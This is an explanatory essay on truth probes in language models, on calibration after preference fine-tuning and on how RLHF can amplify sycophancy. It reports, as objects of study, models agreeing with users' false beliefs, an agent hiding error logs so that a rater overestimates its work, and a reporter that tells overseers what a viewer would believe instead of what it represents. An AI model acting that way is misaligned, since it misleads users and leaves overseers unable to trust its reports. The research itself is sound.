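Pr(x is true and commonly believed) + Pr(x is false or not commonly believed) = 1

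Exactly one of the two descriptions is true of any x, so their probabilities must add up to one. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.95 to Canberra being the capital of Australia, but only 0.3 to this being both true and commonly believed. A probe could then score "Canberra is the capital of Australia" at 0.3 and its negation at 0.7. These scores are consistent, but they would suggest that the model rejects a claim it strongly accepts.

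This example requires the probe to read one property from affirmative sentences and the opposite property from negated ones. If it looked for "true and commonly believed" in both, it would give low scores to a little-known truth and to its negation, and the scores would not add up to one. But the experiment showed that probes can distinguish the two kinds of sentence. Other properties don't require this distinction. Where most people have settled on an answer, they believe either a claim or its negation, so a probe for "most people believe this" would also pass.

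Testing more logical relations would rule out some rival properties, but not all. The property "true in world w" obeys every law of logic for any possible world w, including one with a flat Earth. A similar problem arose with Krestnikov's networks when the errors in their training data followed a consistent rule. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) cites a related proof by Farquhar and colleagues that every probe of this kind has an arbitrary counterpart with the same loss.

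Labels can tie a probe to the actual world, but they exist only for settled questions. Nobody can confidently label "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" or "Humans have free will". Among claims that can be labeled, the true ones are largely the same ones that are easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and found in textbooks. Accuracy and coherence therefore narrow down which property a probe has found but don't settle it. Uniformity and use provide further evidence, because a rival property may not transfer to new subjects or may not affect the model's answers.

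### Tests of all four criteria

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria directly. They trained linear probes on the vectors that pass between layers and on individual attention heads, the parallel units within each layer that copy information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy. There was also evidence of use, because steering the activations (pushing them along a probe's direction) reliably changed the models' later behavior. Coherence was only moderate, as measured by calibrated probes and by testing probes on different datasets from the ones used for training. Uniformity depended on the probe's training, with diverse data producing truth directions consistent across subjects.

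The results were especially good for single attention heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results support attributing beliefs to language models on some standard accounts of belief. One such account is minimal functionalism, which roughly holds that a state is a belief if it plays the basic role of a belief. Other studies make it less clear that one direction can play that role everywhere.

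Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that how well a probe works depends heavily on which layer it reads. They measured how often a probe scored a random true statement above a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 means the false statement always scored higher. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on similar sentences from the fourth layer onwards. But on negated sentences it scored close to 0 between the fourth and tenth layers, and only did well from the middle layers on. Probes on early layers may therefore have picked up the form of the sentence together with its truth. The choice of layer doesn't fully explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed, since they read some of the last layers, but that study also used an older model, more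 varied sentences and a more flexible kind of probe.

Probes also transferred poorly to harder statements. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The activations for the longer lists thus contained some information about truth that the first probe did not detect. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one. All their models had at most nine billion parameters, so larger ones may be more consistent.

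Earlier sentences can also change a probe's output for a claim. Schouten and colleagues gave models a description of a picture, such as "Four children are playing in some water", followed by the claim that the children are wet. The description should make the claim more credible, while an unrelated sentence should make no difference. In four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, relevant descriptions generally changed the probes' outputs, but irrelevant ones often did too. Moving the description's activations along the truth direction also tended to change the output for the later claim, which suggests the models partly used this direction to draw inferences.

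*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports more direct evidence that models use such representations. It examined when models retract an answer they have just given. An internal direction that classified the answer as correct or incorrect helped predict whether they would, even when the classification was wrong. Steering towards "correct" suppressed retractions, and steering towards "incorrect" strongly encouraged them. This is much like a belief, since people also act on what they take to be true, whether or not they are right.

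A representation can still be uniform without being useful to the model. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic answers, which the model had changed to match a user's opinion. Training one probe on all the datasets solved this, so a more general truth direction existed.

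To find out whether models use this direction, Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model while it compared correct and incorrect answers to 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth mostly increased the model's preference for the correct answer, by 0.05 on average in log probability, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small, and Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction reduced the preference because it also contained information about sycophancy, which was irrelevant to the questions. Still, the result is a reason to test uniformity and use on the same direction, because one direction might satisfy the first criterion and another the second without either being much like a belief.

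### Whose belief a probe has found

Suppose a prompt begins with several paragraphs by someone who believes the Earth is flat. He says that NASA fakes its photographs and that the horizon always looks level. A base model would probably continue in the same way, since its task is to predict what this author writes next. In a chat, the paragraphs would come from the user, and the model would reply as a different character, usually a helpful assistant. A probe on the model's activations might pick up what the model itself represents, what it infers about the author, or what would suit the character it is playing.

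Levinstein and Herrmann include "believed by person X" in their list of properties that a probe could mistake for truth. Whether it can be ruled out depends on the claims:

| Claim | Is it true? | Would the flat-earther agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia. | No | No |
| Ships disappear hull first because the Earth curves. | Yes | No |
| Antarctica is a wall of ice around the edge of the Earth. | No | Yes |

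Truth and the author's opinion coincide in the claims about Paris, so a researcher cannot use these claims to tell which one a representation tracks. Most datasets for training probes consist of claims like these. The researcher can use the claims about ships and Antarctica instead, but only by also varying who is speaking.

A model may well represent several points of view at once. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes tests on stories in which the main character might not know something that an all-knowing observer would. In Mistral-7B, many attention heads carried information about the observer's belief. Most heads revealed nothing about the character's belief, but probes on a small group in the middle layers identified it more than 80% of the time. Some heads carried information about both beliefs. Because the observer's belief is whatever is true in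 the story, finding it does not show what the model believes about the real world.

Sturgeon and colleagues studied how a model represents outdated beliefs when it plays someone who held them. They used 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and compared two sets of false claims on the same topics. The character would have accepted one set, such as the claim that an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether carries light waves, and rejected the other. When instructed to play these characters, Llama 3.3 70B always identified itself correctly in the role. But its truth scores for the two sets remained close, so it was not representing the character's false beliefs as true.

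Fine-tuning produced larger changes, and their size depended on the kind of fine-tuning. The researchers trained some models on 300 in-character answers and others with a more thorough method that starts from a written description of the character's worldview. For comparison, they examined emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on other subjects. Because fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction, they trained a new probe for each of these models. They scaled the probe scores so that ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also put false claims into the model's replies, then challenged the model or asked it questions that depended on those claims.

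| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in truth score for false claims | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Thorough character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The figures for emergent misalignment come from different claims, and the rise in truth score covers only the claims that shifted most, such as denials of historical atrocities. The two kinds of character training can be compared more fairly. After training on 300 answers in character, models usually abandoned a false claim when challenged, often while still speaking as the character. After the thorough training, they defended most of the claims, and the probe scores moved somewhat further towards true than after the 300 answers.

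These scores should be treated with caution because the probe may partly measure how plausible a claim sounds. The character's false beliefs scored about 0.43 after the lighter training, only 0.05 higher than before, so they must have started near 0.38, well above ordinary falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe could be tracking likelihood or coherence. Its scores helped predict which claims a model would defend, but only weakly.

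A model told to play a flat-earther would probably write that the Earth is flat while continuing to represent it as round. It is less clear what happens when the model only reads text by a flat-earther. Schouten and colleagues point out that a model could treat an earlier sentence as true just because the text asserts it, or could weigh the sentence by its own confidence that it is true. If a probe's truth score for "The Earth is flat" rose after the flat-earther's paragraphs, the model might have come to represent the Earth as flat, or the probe might have detected the author's opinion.

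There is a stronger case for calling a representation the model's own if it stays the same when the speaker changes and helps predict what different speakers say. A representation of the Earth as round might help a model predict both an astronomer's lecture and which observations a flat-earther will have to explain away, in which case it would belong to neither speaker. It might still reflect popular opinion, since most people know that the Earth is round, and Schouten and colleagues accept that they cannot easily separate a model's beliefs from commonly held ones. The capital of Australia would be a better test, because many people think it is Sydney. If a model consistently represented it as Canberra, even after reading text by people convinced that it was Sydney, popular opinion would be a poor explanation, though the model could still be representing what encyclopedias say.

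## Confidence before and after preference fine-tuning

Language models, like people, hold some beliefs more confidently than others. Researchers can study this without a probe by comparing a model's confidence with how often it is right. A model is calibrated if the two match, so that the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Pretraining scores a model's probabilities, whereas preference fine-tuning scores its answers, which is a reason to expect fine-tuning to change calibration.

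### Three kinds of calibration

A model is token-calibrated if the probabilities it gives to single tokens match how often those tokens come next. For example, about 70% of the tokens it gives a probability of 0.7 should come next. On a multiple-choice question, where the whole answer is A, B, C or D, the probability of the token is also the model's confidence in the answer. On an open question, the probability also depends on wording, so it is a weaker measure of confidence. A model may answer "Paris" or "It's Paris" when asked for the capital of France, and a low probability for "It's" does not indicate doubt about the city.

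To study semantic calibration, researchers put the same question to a model many times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and treat the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of 50 answers name Paris, the model's semantic confidence in Paris is 70%.

Calibration of stated confidence concerns what the model writes about its own certainty, such as "I'm 70% sure" or "probably".

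A model's confidence can be low by one of these measures and appear high by another. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. The three different answers suggest very low semantic confidence, yet each was just a date, with no expression of doubt.

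Researchers usually summarise miscalibration as the expected calibration error. They sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. If a model is 90% confident in half its answers and 60% confident in the rest, but is right 60% of the time in both cases, its error is 0.15.

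### Why prediction favours calibrated answers

Pretraining favours token calibration because the predictive loss is a proper scoring rule. Semantic calibration is more surprising, because the loss does not group answers by meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that pretraining also produces semantic calibration under certain conditions.

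Suppose that whenever a model is 70% confident in an answer, it is right only 60% of the time. One could improve it by multiplying the probability of every string that expresses its favoured answer by 6/7, and the probability of every other string by 4/3. This lowers its confidence to 60%, and the probabilities still add up to one. When the favoured answer is right, the loss rises by log₂(7/6), or 0.222 bits. When it is wrong, the loss falls by log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. The average change is

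0.6 × 0.222 − 0.4 × 0.415 ≈ −0.03 bits per question

To make this adjustment, the model only needs to detect which questions it answers with 70% confidence, not which answers are right. Training that lowers the loss should therefore tend to remove the gap. But the reduction in loss shrinks quickly as the gap closes. If the model were right 69% of the time, the adjustment would lower the loss by only about 0.0003 bits, so small errors may well remain.

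The model also needs some estimate of where its answer is heading. It writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely however it phrases the answer, it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token onwards. The estimate is easy for the capital of France, but in a long calculation the model may have no good estimate of its final answer until it has worked through the steps.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove part of this argument. They show that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They also show that the adjustment takes only a small extra computation if the model can already estimate, at each point in its answer, how likely it is to give its favoured answer. They assume without proof that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn, and they do not prove that an adjustment that is easy to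 compute is also easy to learn.

The theory also applies only to questions that resemble the training text. For example, Nakkiran and colleagues say the theory gives no reason to expect calibration on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions.

### Testing the prediction

They tested the theory in more than 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The four datasets were GSM8K (school-level mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), and TriviaQA and SimpleQA (both factual questions). Prompts asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning. Each model answered each question 50 times, and another language model grouped differently worded answers to the factual questions by meaning.

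Base models giving short or one-sentence answers were reliably calibrated, and small models did about as well as large ones. On OpenMathInstruct-2, Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had smoothed expected calibration errors of 0.017 to 0.031 in these two styles. The errors ranged from 0.10 to 0.95 when the same base models reasoned step by step or when their instruction-tuned versions answered in any style. The highest errors are possible because the problems are hard, and a model that is nearly always wrong but nearly always gives the same answer to a given problem has an error close to 1.

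Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts ended in a different one. The model's confidence in the most common answer was therefore well below that answer's accuracy.

The theory attributes this to the model's inability to predict its own answer, an explanation that Nakkiran and colleagues tested directly. They trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, how often the model would reach each final answer. The add-ons could do this without identifying the correct answer. Where they predicted well, the original model was also well calibrated. They predicted poorly for step-by-step answers and for the smallest model's full-sentence answers, and calibration was poor in those cases too. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the contrast between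 base and instruction-tuned models, because those differ in many ways, but it covers only one family of models and one dataset.

The most informative comparison for preference fine-tuning is between three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one further trained on example answers, and one also trained with direct preference optimisation. The first two were fairly well calibrated, and the third was significantly miscalibrated. Since training on example answers uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, this suggests that the change of objective matters more than the change from documents to conversations.

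A simple calculation shows why a reward can cause overconfidence. Suppose that, given everything a model has learned, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. The model gives A with frequency q and otherwise gives B, and a right answer earns 1 point. Its expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The expected reward is highest when q = 1, so a model that maximised it would always answer A. Its semantic confidence would be 100% and its accuracy 60%. (The usual penalty for drifting from the earlier model would keep q below 1.) Such a model might still represent A as only 60% likely. Semantic overconfidence can therefore arise just because a model consistently gives its best answer, and it doesn't show that the model has lost track of its uncertainty.

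Nakkiran and colleagues' theory does not guarantee calibration once training stops using a proper scoring rule, but a fine-tuned model may still be calibrated. For example, Ministral 8B, an instruction-tuned model, had calibration errors of only about 0.02 on OpenMathInstruct-2 in two of the three answer styles.

### Measurements since GPT-4

OpenAI's well-known 2023 plots, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, compare GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The two matched closely after pretraining and much less closely after reinforcement learning.

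In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) made the same comparison for six newer models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They used MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, and measured confidence in several ways. To separate the effect of training from that of the chat format, they also gave the instruction-tuned models the plain prompt used for base models. The table shows the expected calibration error, averaged over the six models.

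| Measure of confidence | Base model | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each option's letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked whether an option is correct | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Percentage the model states | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Choice from a scale of "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

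Calibration worsened on every measure, mostly because of the training and only slightly because of the chat format. The size of the change varied greatly between models. Calibration error, measured from the probabilities of the option letters, rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for the largest Llama model and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma model. Accuracy improved at the same time, so worse answers do not explain the change. But developers combine several kinds of post-training, and this comparison cannot show how much of the worsening came from preference fine-tuning.

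The base models' stated percentages were already poor, partly because the researchers asked about all four options separately, and a model that claims 90% confidence in each has an error of 0.65. There is also less reason to expect these percentages to be accurate, because predicting text rewards a model for having the right probabilities but not for describing them correctly.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also compared models' confidence in the same answer when it was presented as the model's own reply and as part of the user's message. The models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident, on average, when the answer appeared to be their own.

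Unprompted hedging is also an unreliable sign of whether an answer is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of the time) than when they were right (11.1%). But 40.2% of unhedged answers were still wrong, compared with 64.0% of hedged ones. A reader given one right and one wrong answer, and judging only by how confident they sounded, would pick the right one about 56% of the time.

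*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B with a reward for sycophancy. Despite the paper's title, the model's calibration error was only 0.006 higher than the base model's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). The training made only two passes over the data, so a longer run might have a larger effect.

According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), post-training harms calibration because developers optimise what they measure and generally do not measure calibration. If so, the damage may be avoidable. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a reward that includes calibration.

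### Why a calibrated model still makes false statements

When a calibrated model assigns 70% confidence to its answers, 30% of them are wrong. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it can still be calibrated by giving every date a probability of 1/365, but almost any date it writes will be wrong.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) use this to derive a lower bound on how often a base model hallucinates (produces plausible falsehoods). The bound applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts.

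Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 true statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only statement of that person's birthday. We can estimate how often new text will give a birthday that the corpus lacks by removing one of the 1,000 statements at random and treating it as new text. The remaining corpus lacks that birthday if the statement was one of the 200, which happens 20% of the time. About 20% of further birthday statements should therefore give birthdays that the original corpus lacks.

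A model that only repeated birthdays from the corpus would be miscalibrated, because it would give 100% of its probability to statements that make up about 80% of text about birthdays. A calibrated model has to spread about 20% of its probability over birthdays that aren't in the corpus. It has no way to distinguish the true ones, and only one of the 365 possible birthdays for each person is true, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

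Under the bound, the hallucination rate is, with high probability, at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, minus the model's miscalibration and two corrections. One correction is small when possible falsehoods far outnumber facts, and the other is small when the corpus is large.

The proof assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the bound becomes uninformative once the corpus is too large relative to the number of possible unseen statements, and that removing this limit requires another assumption. Kalai and Vempala also considered only text generated without a prompt. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues extends the result to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know".

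The bound does not apply to facts that appear many times. Most publications are listed in several places, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references. They suggest limited capacity to store titles may be one cause of invented references. The bound also does not apply to arithmetic, because a model can learn the rules.

The result does not make hallucination inevitable after post-training either. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it is not calibrated in their sense, because its output doesn't match the distribution of the training text. Fine-tuning may similarly reduce falsehoods by moving a model away from calibration, so losing calibration does not always make a model less honest. But this cannot explain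 the errors on MMLU, because those questions did not offer "I don't know" as an option.

### How grading rewards guessing

Even if post-training can teach a model to admit ignorance, models still guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how developers evaluate models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood.

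Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, guessing earns 0.3 points on average. Under this rule, guessing is worthwhile even with a 1% chance of being right. If a wrong answer instead costs 1 point, guessing earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so "I don't know" scores better.

Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state a confidence threshold t and that each wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

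p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, as in the example, and with a threshold of 90% it loses 9. The partial credit that K2-Horizon's developers gave for admitting ignorance is equivalent to a threshold of 25%, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right would still score higher on average than admitting ignorance.

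The arithmetic is sound, but how much it explains is less clear. A benchmark score does not change a model's parameters, so it affects training only if developers use it to choose models and methods, or train on tasks graded the same way. Both are plausible, but Kalai and colleagues did not test whether models guess less when the grading changes.

Right-or-wrong grading also explains guessing better than it explains the lack of hedging. If a grader checks only the date, "probably 30 September" earns the same point as "30 September", so the model gains nothing by leaving out "probably". Preference fine-tuning may provide an incentive to leave it out. Leng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often favour answers expressed with high confidence, whether or not they are correct.

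## The argument that training for approval separates statements from beliefs

A preference for confident wording changes how a model phrases its answers. Raters may also prefer an answer that is wrong, and training then pushes the model towards giving it, whatever the model represents about the fact. The argument that this separates statements from beliefs has four premises:

1. In preference fine-tuning, the reward for an answer depends on a rater's judgement, or on a reward model's prediction of it.
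2. On some questions, raters favour a false answer over a true one.
3. Training makes the favoured answers more probable.
4. The reward does not act directly on the model's representation of the fact.

If all four hold and the model begins with an accurate representation, training can teach it to produce a false statement without changing that representation. This would be decoupling, in which the model's statements about a fact depend less on its representation of that fact.

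Premise 1 simply describes the method, though it does not cover rewards from a program that checks the answer. Premise 2 is a claim about people and needs evidence. Premise 3 is safe as a claim about the direction of the effect, but working out the size takes some mathematics. Premise 4 is true of the usual objectives, but it shows only that the representation could survive, not that it will.

### Do raters favour false answers?

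In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for such a bias in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices between answers. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being chosen. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features. But truthfulness also helped, and no feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

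Another test directly compared true and false answers. In each of 266 cases, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. One answer agreed convincingly, while another corrected the user and explained why. Crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, preferred the false answer to the explained correction in 45% of the hardest cases. It preferred the false answer to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time.

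This test was demanding because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each false answer from 4,096 attempts, and the crowdworkers could not look anything up. But training also searches for answers that score well, so unusually persuasive falsehoods are relevant. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so a false answer could appeal to their own beliefs only if they happened to share the mistake.

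More recent evidence suggests that the general preference for agreement is weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far answers agreed with the user in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with the rest tied. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time. The figure was also 59% in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, but only 52% in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries.

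Agreement is often appropriate, and many of the larger gaps appeared where the user was right. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the preferred answer was still more agreeable on balance in Chatbot Arena, by 23.4 percentage points. The gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment it was 2.3 points in the opposite direction. The bias therefore seems to depend on who the raters are, what the developers ask them and what the conversation is about. People don't always reward flattery, but premise 2 requires only that they do so on some questions.

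Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a reward model could learn to favour agreement from cases where agreement was justified. If most users in a dataset make correct claims, raters will rightly favour answers that agree with them. A reward model fitted to those choices may then reward agreement in general, including with users who are wrong. Premise 2 would then be true of the reward model but false of the raters, none of whom preferred a falsehood.

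People may judge differently when the flattery is aimed at them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. Some imagined being in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be wrong, and read an answer that sided with either them or the community. Others discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. In both settings, participants trusted the flattering answers more and rated their quality higher. The 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, which covers two of the experiments, reports that quality ratings were 9% higher for the flattering answers in each.

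Participants also rated the two kinds of answer as about equally objective, according to Fortune (2026), so they may not have noticed the flattery. They were rating personal advice, which the study compared with other people's moral judgements. The ratings are good evidence that people reward validation but only indirect evidence about factual errors.

When a language model acts as the rater, its instructions can have an effect similar to flattery, even though the model is not flattered. If it is told to value supportiveness or social harmony, it may mark down an answer for correcting the user.

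### Raters who see only part of the evidence

Raters with no bias towards agreement can also favour the wrong answer, because they may not see everything that matters. In *When Your AI Deceives You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues analysed what happens when a rater judges an agent's work from incomplete observations. For example, an agent may have to install software while the rater sees only a log. If the installation fails and the agent has hidden the error messages, the log looks clean and the rater may conclude that the installation succeeded.

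Let G be the value of what the agent really achieved and Ĝ the value the rater believes it achieved. Then

Ĝ = G + overestimate − underestimate

A rater who compares pieces of work by their apparent value trains the agent to maximise the average of Ĝ. If the resulting behaviour is worse than the best possible behaviour but looks at least as good to the rater, the rater must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than the best behaviour. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. Hiding errors is an example of deceptive inflation. An agent overjustifies when its work suffers because it spends effort on showing the rater a detailed log of what it has done well.

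For instance, an installation might succeed 70% of the time. If the agent leaves errors in the log, the rater credits it with a 70% success rate. If the agent hides them and the rater takes every clean log for a success, the rate appears to be 100%. Hiding errors therefore earns more reward than showing them, even if it lowers the real success rate to 60%. A rater who knew the agent might hide errors would discount clean logs, so the reward for hiding errors depends on what raters believe about the evidence they are missing.

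People ask questions when they don't know the answers, so they often can't tell whether a reply is true. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate a shop in which an assistant can see a table of each product's features but the customer can see only the price. A customer who asks for a phone with 5G and hears that the cheapest one has it will be pleased at first. If the customer rates the conversation before using the phone, the rating cannot reflect whether the answer was true.

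### How training amplifies a preference

Preference fine-tuning usually aims to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the earlier model:

E[r(x, y)] − β D(π‖π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, r is the reward, π₀ gives the probabilities of answers before this stage and π gives the new ones. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured with natural logarithms, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The optimum multiplies each answer's original probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β:

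π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

β log Z(x) − β D(π‖π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and equals zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the same formula but uses β for what is 1/β here.

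Suppose the base model gives a certain false answer 20% of the time and the true one 80% of the time, while raters prefer the false answer in 60% of comparisons. Under the usual model of raters' choices, the gap between the two rewards is the logarithm of the odds, log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Before training, the odds of the false answer are 1 to 4. Training multiplies them by

(0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

With β = 1 the factor is 1.5, and the false answer's share rises from 20% to about 27%. With β = 0.1 the factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the share rises to about 94%. The raters' modest preference for the false answer is the same in both cases, so the larger increase comes from the weaker penalty.

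If raters instead prefer the true answer 60% of the time, the same calculation gives a fall in the false answer's probability to about 14% with β = 1 and to 0.4% with β = 0.1. Preference fine-tuning may therefore make a model more truthful on most questions but less truthful on the minority where raters prefer the false answer.

Shapira and colleagues extend this calculation to prompts with many possible answers. Let p be the original share of answers that endorse the user's false belief. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over those answers, and m₀ the average over the rest. The optimum changes the share by

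p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

In the example with β = 1, this is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.1, or about 7 percentage points. The factor p(1 − p) is tiny when the base model nearly always gives the same kind of answer. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its knowledge regardless of what the user thinks is practically immune to this effect. That holds only if the penalty is strong enough. A false answer that starts at 1% and wins 60% of comparisons reaches only 1.5% with β = 1, but 37% with β = 0.1.

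The exponential also gives great weight to a few very persuasive answers. Suppose all corrections have a reward of 0, 99% of agreeing answers have a reward of −1, and the other 1%, the persuasive ones, have a reward of 2. Raters would choose an ordinary agreeing answer over a correction 27% of the time, but a persuasive one 88% of the time. If 20% of answers agree before training, about 10% agree after training with β = 1, but almost 100% agree with β = 0.1, and nearly all of those are persuasive. A small amount of training could therefore make a model seem more honest, and more training of the same kind could reverse the effect.

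Counting which side is favoured in more comparisons can also be misleading. In their analysis, the effect of weak training depends on the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins, taken over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. If an agreeing answer beats each of nine corrections 55% of the time but beats a tenth, excellent correction only 1% of the time, it is the favourite in nine of the ten pairs. Yet the average log-odds are about −0.28, so weak training would favour correction.

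Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. The prompts were factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they collected 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers received a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers had instructed a model to write both kinds of answer, so the scores may partly reflect how well it followed each instruction. But because the questions had known answers, the result supports premise 2, as it applies to reward models, more directly than the ratings of personal advice do.

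Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might cause this bias. Raters may value an answer that spares the user embarrassment, even if they know the user is wrong. Or they may share the user's mistake and reward the answer they think is true. If raters often share the user's mistake, the bias should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The researchers did not test this conjecture.

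All these calculations assume that the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly and that training reaches the optimum. In practice, reward models are trained on limited data, and training stops before the optimum. The formulas are therefore most useful for showing which way training pushes and what makes it push harder.

### Reporting and simulating

The formula for the optimum contains the original probabilities and the reward but no term for what the model represents, so it does not determine which computation will produce the new answers.

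Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described two candidates in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and one component, the predictor, predicts what a camera there will show. People train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" from the predictor's activations. They can supply correct answers only when they can tell what happened.

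The reporter could learn to translate what the predictor represents about the diamond into words, or it could learn to work out what a person watching the video would believe and give that as its answer. Both methods give the right answer whenever the video clearly shows what happened. But suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. A reporter that translates will answer that the diamond is gone, provided the predictor represents the theft, while one that simulates a person will answer that it is still there.

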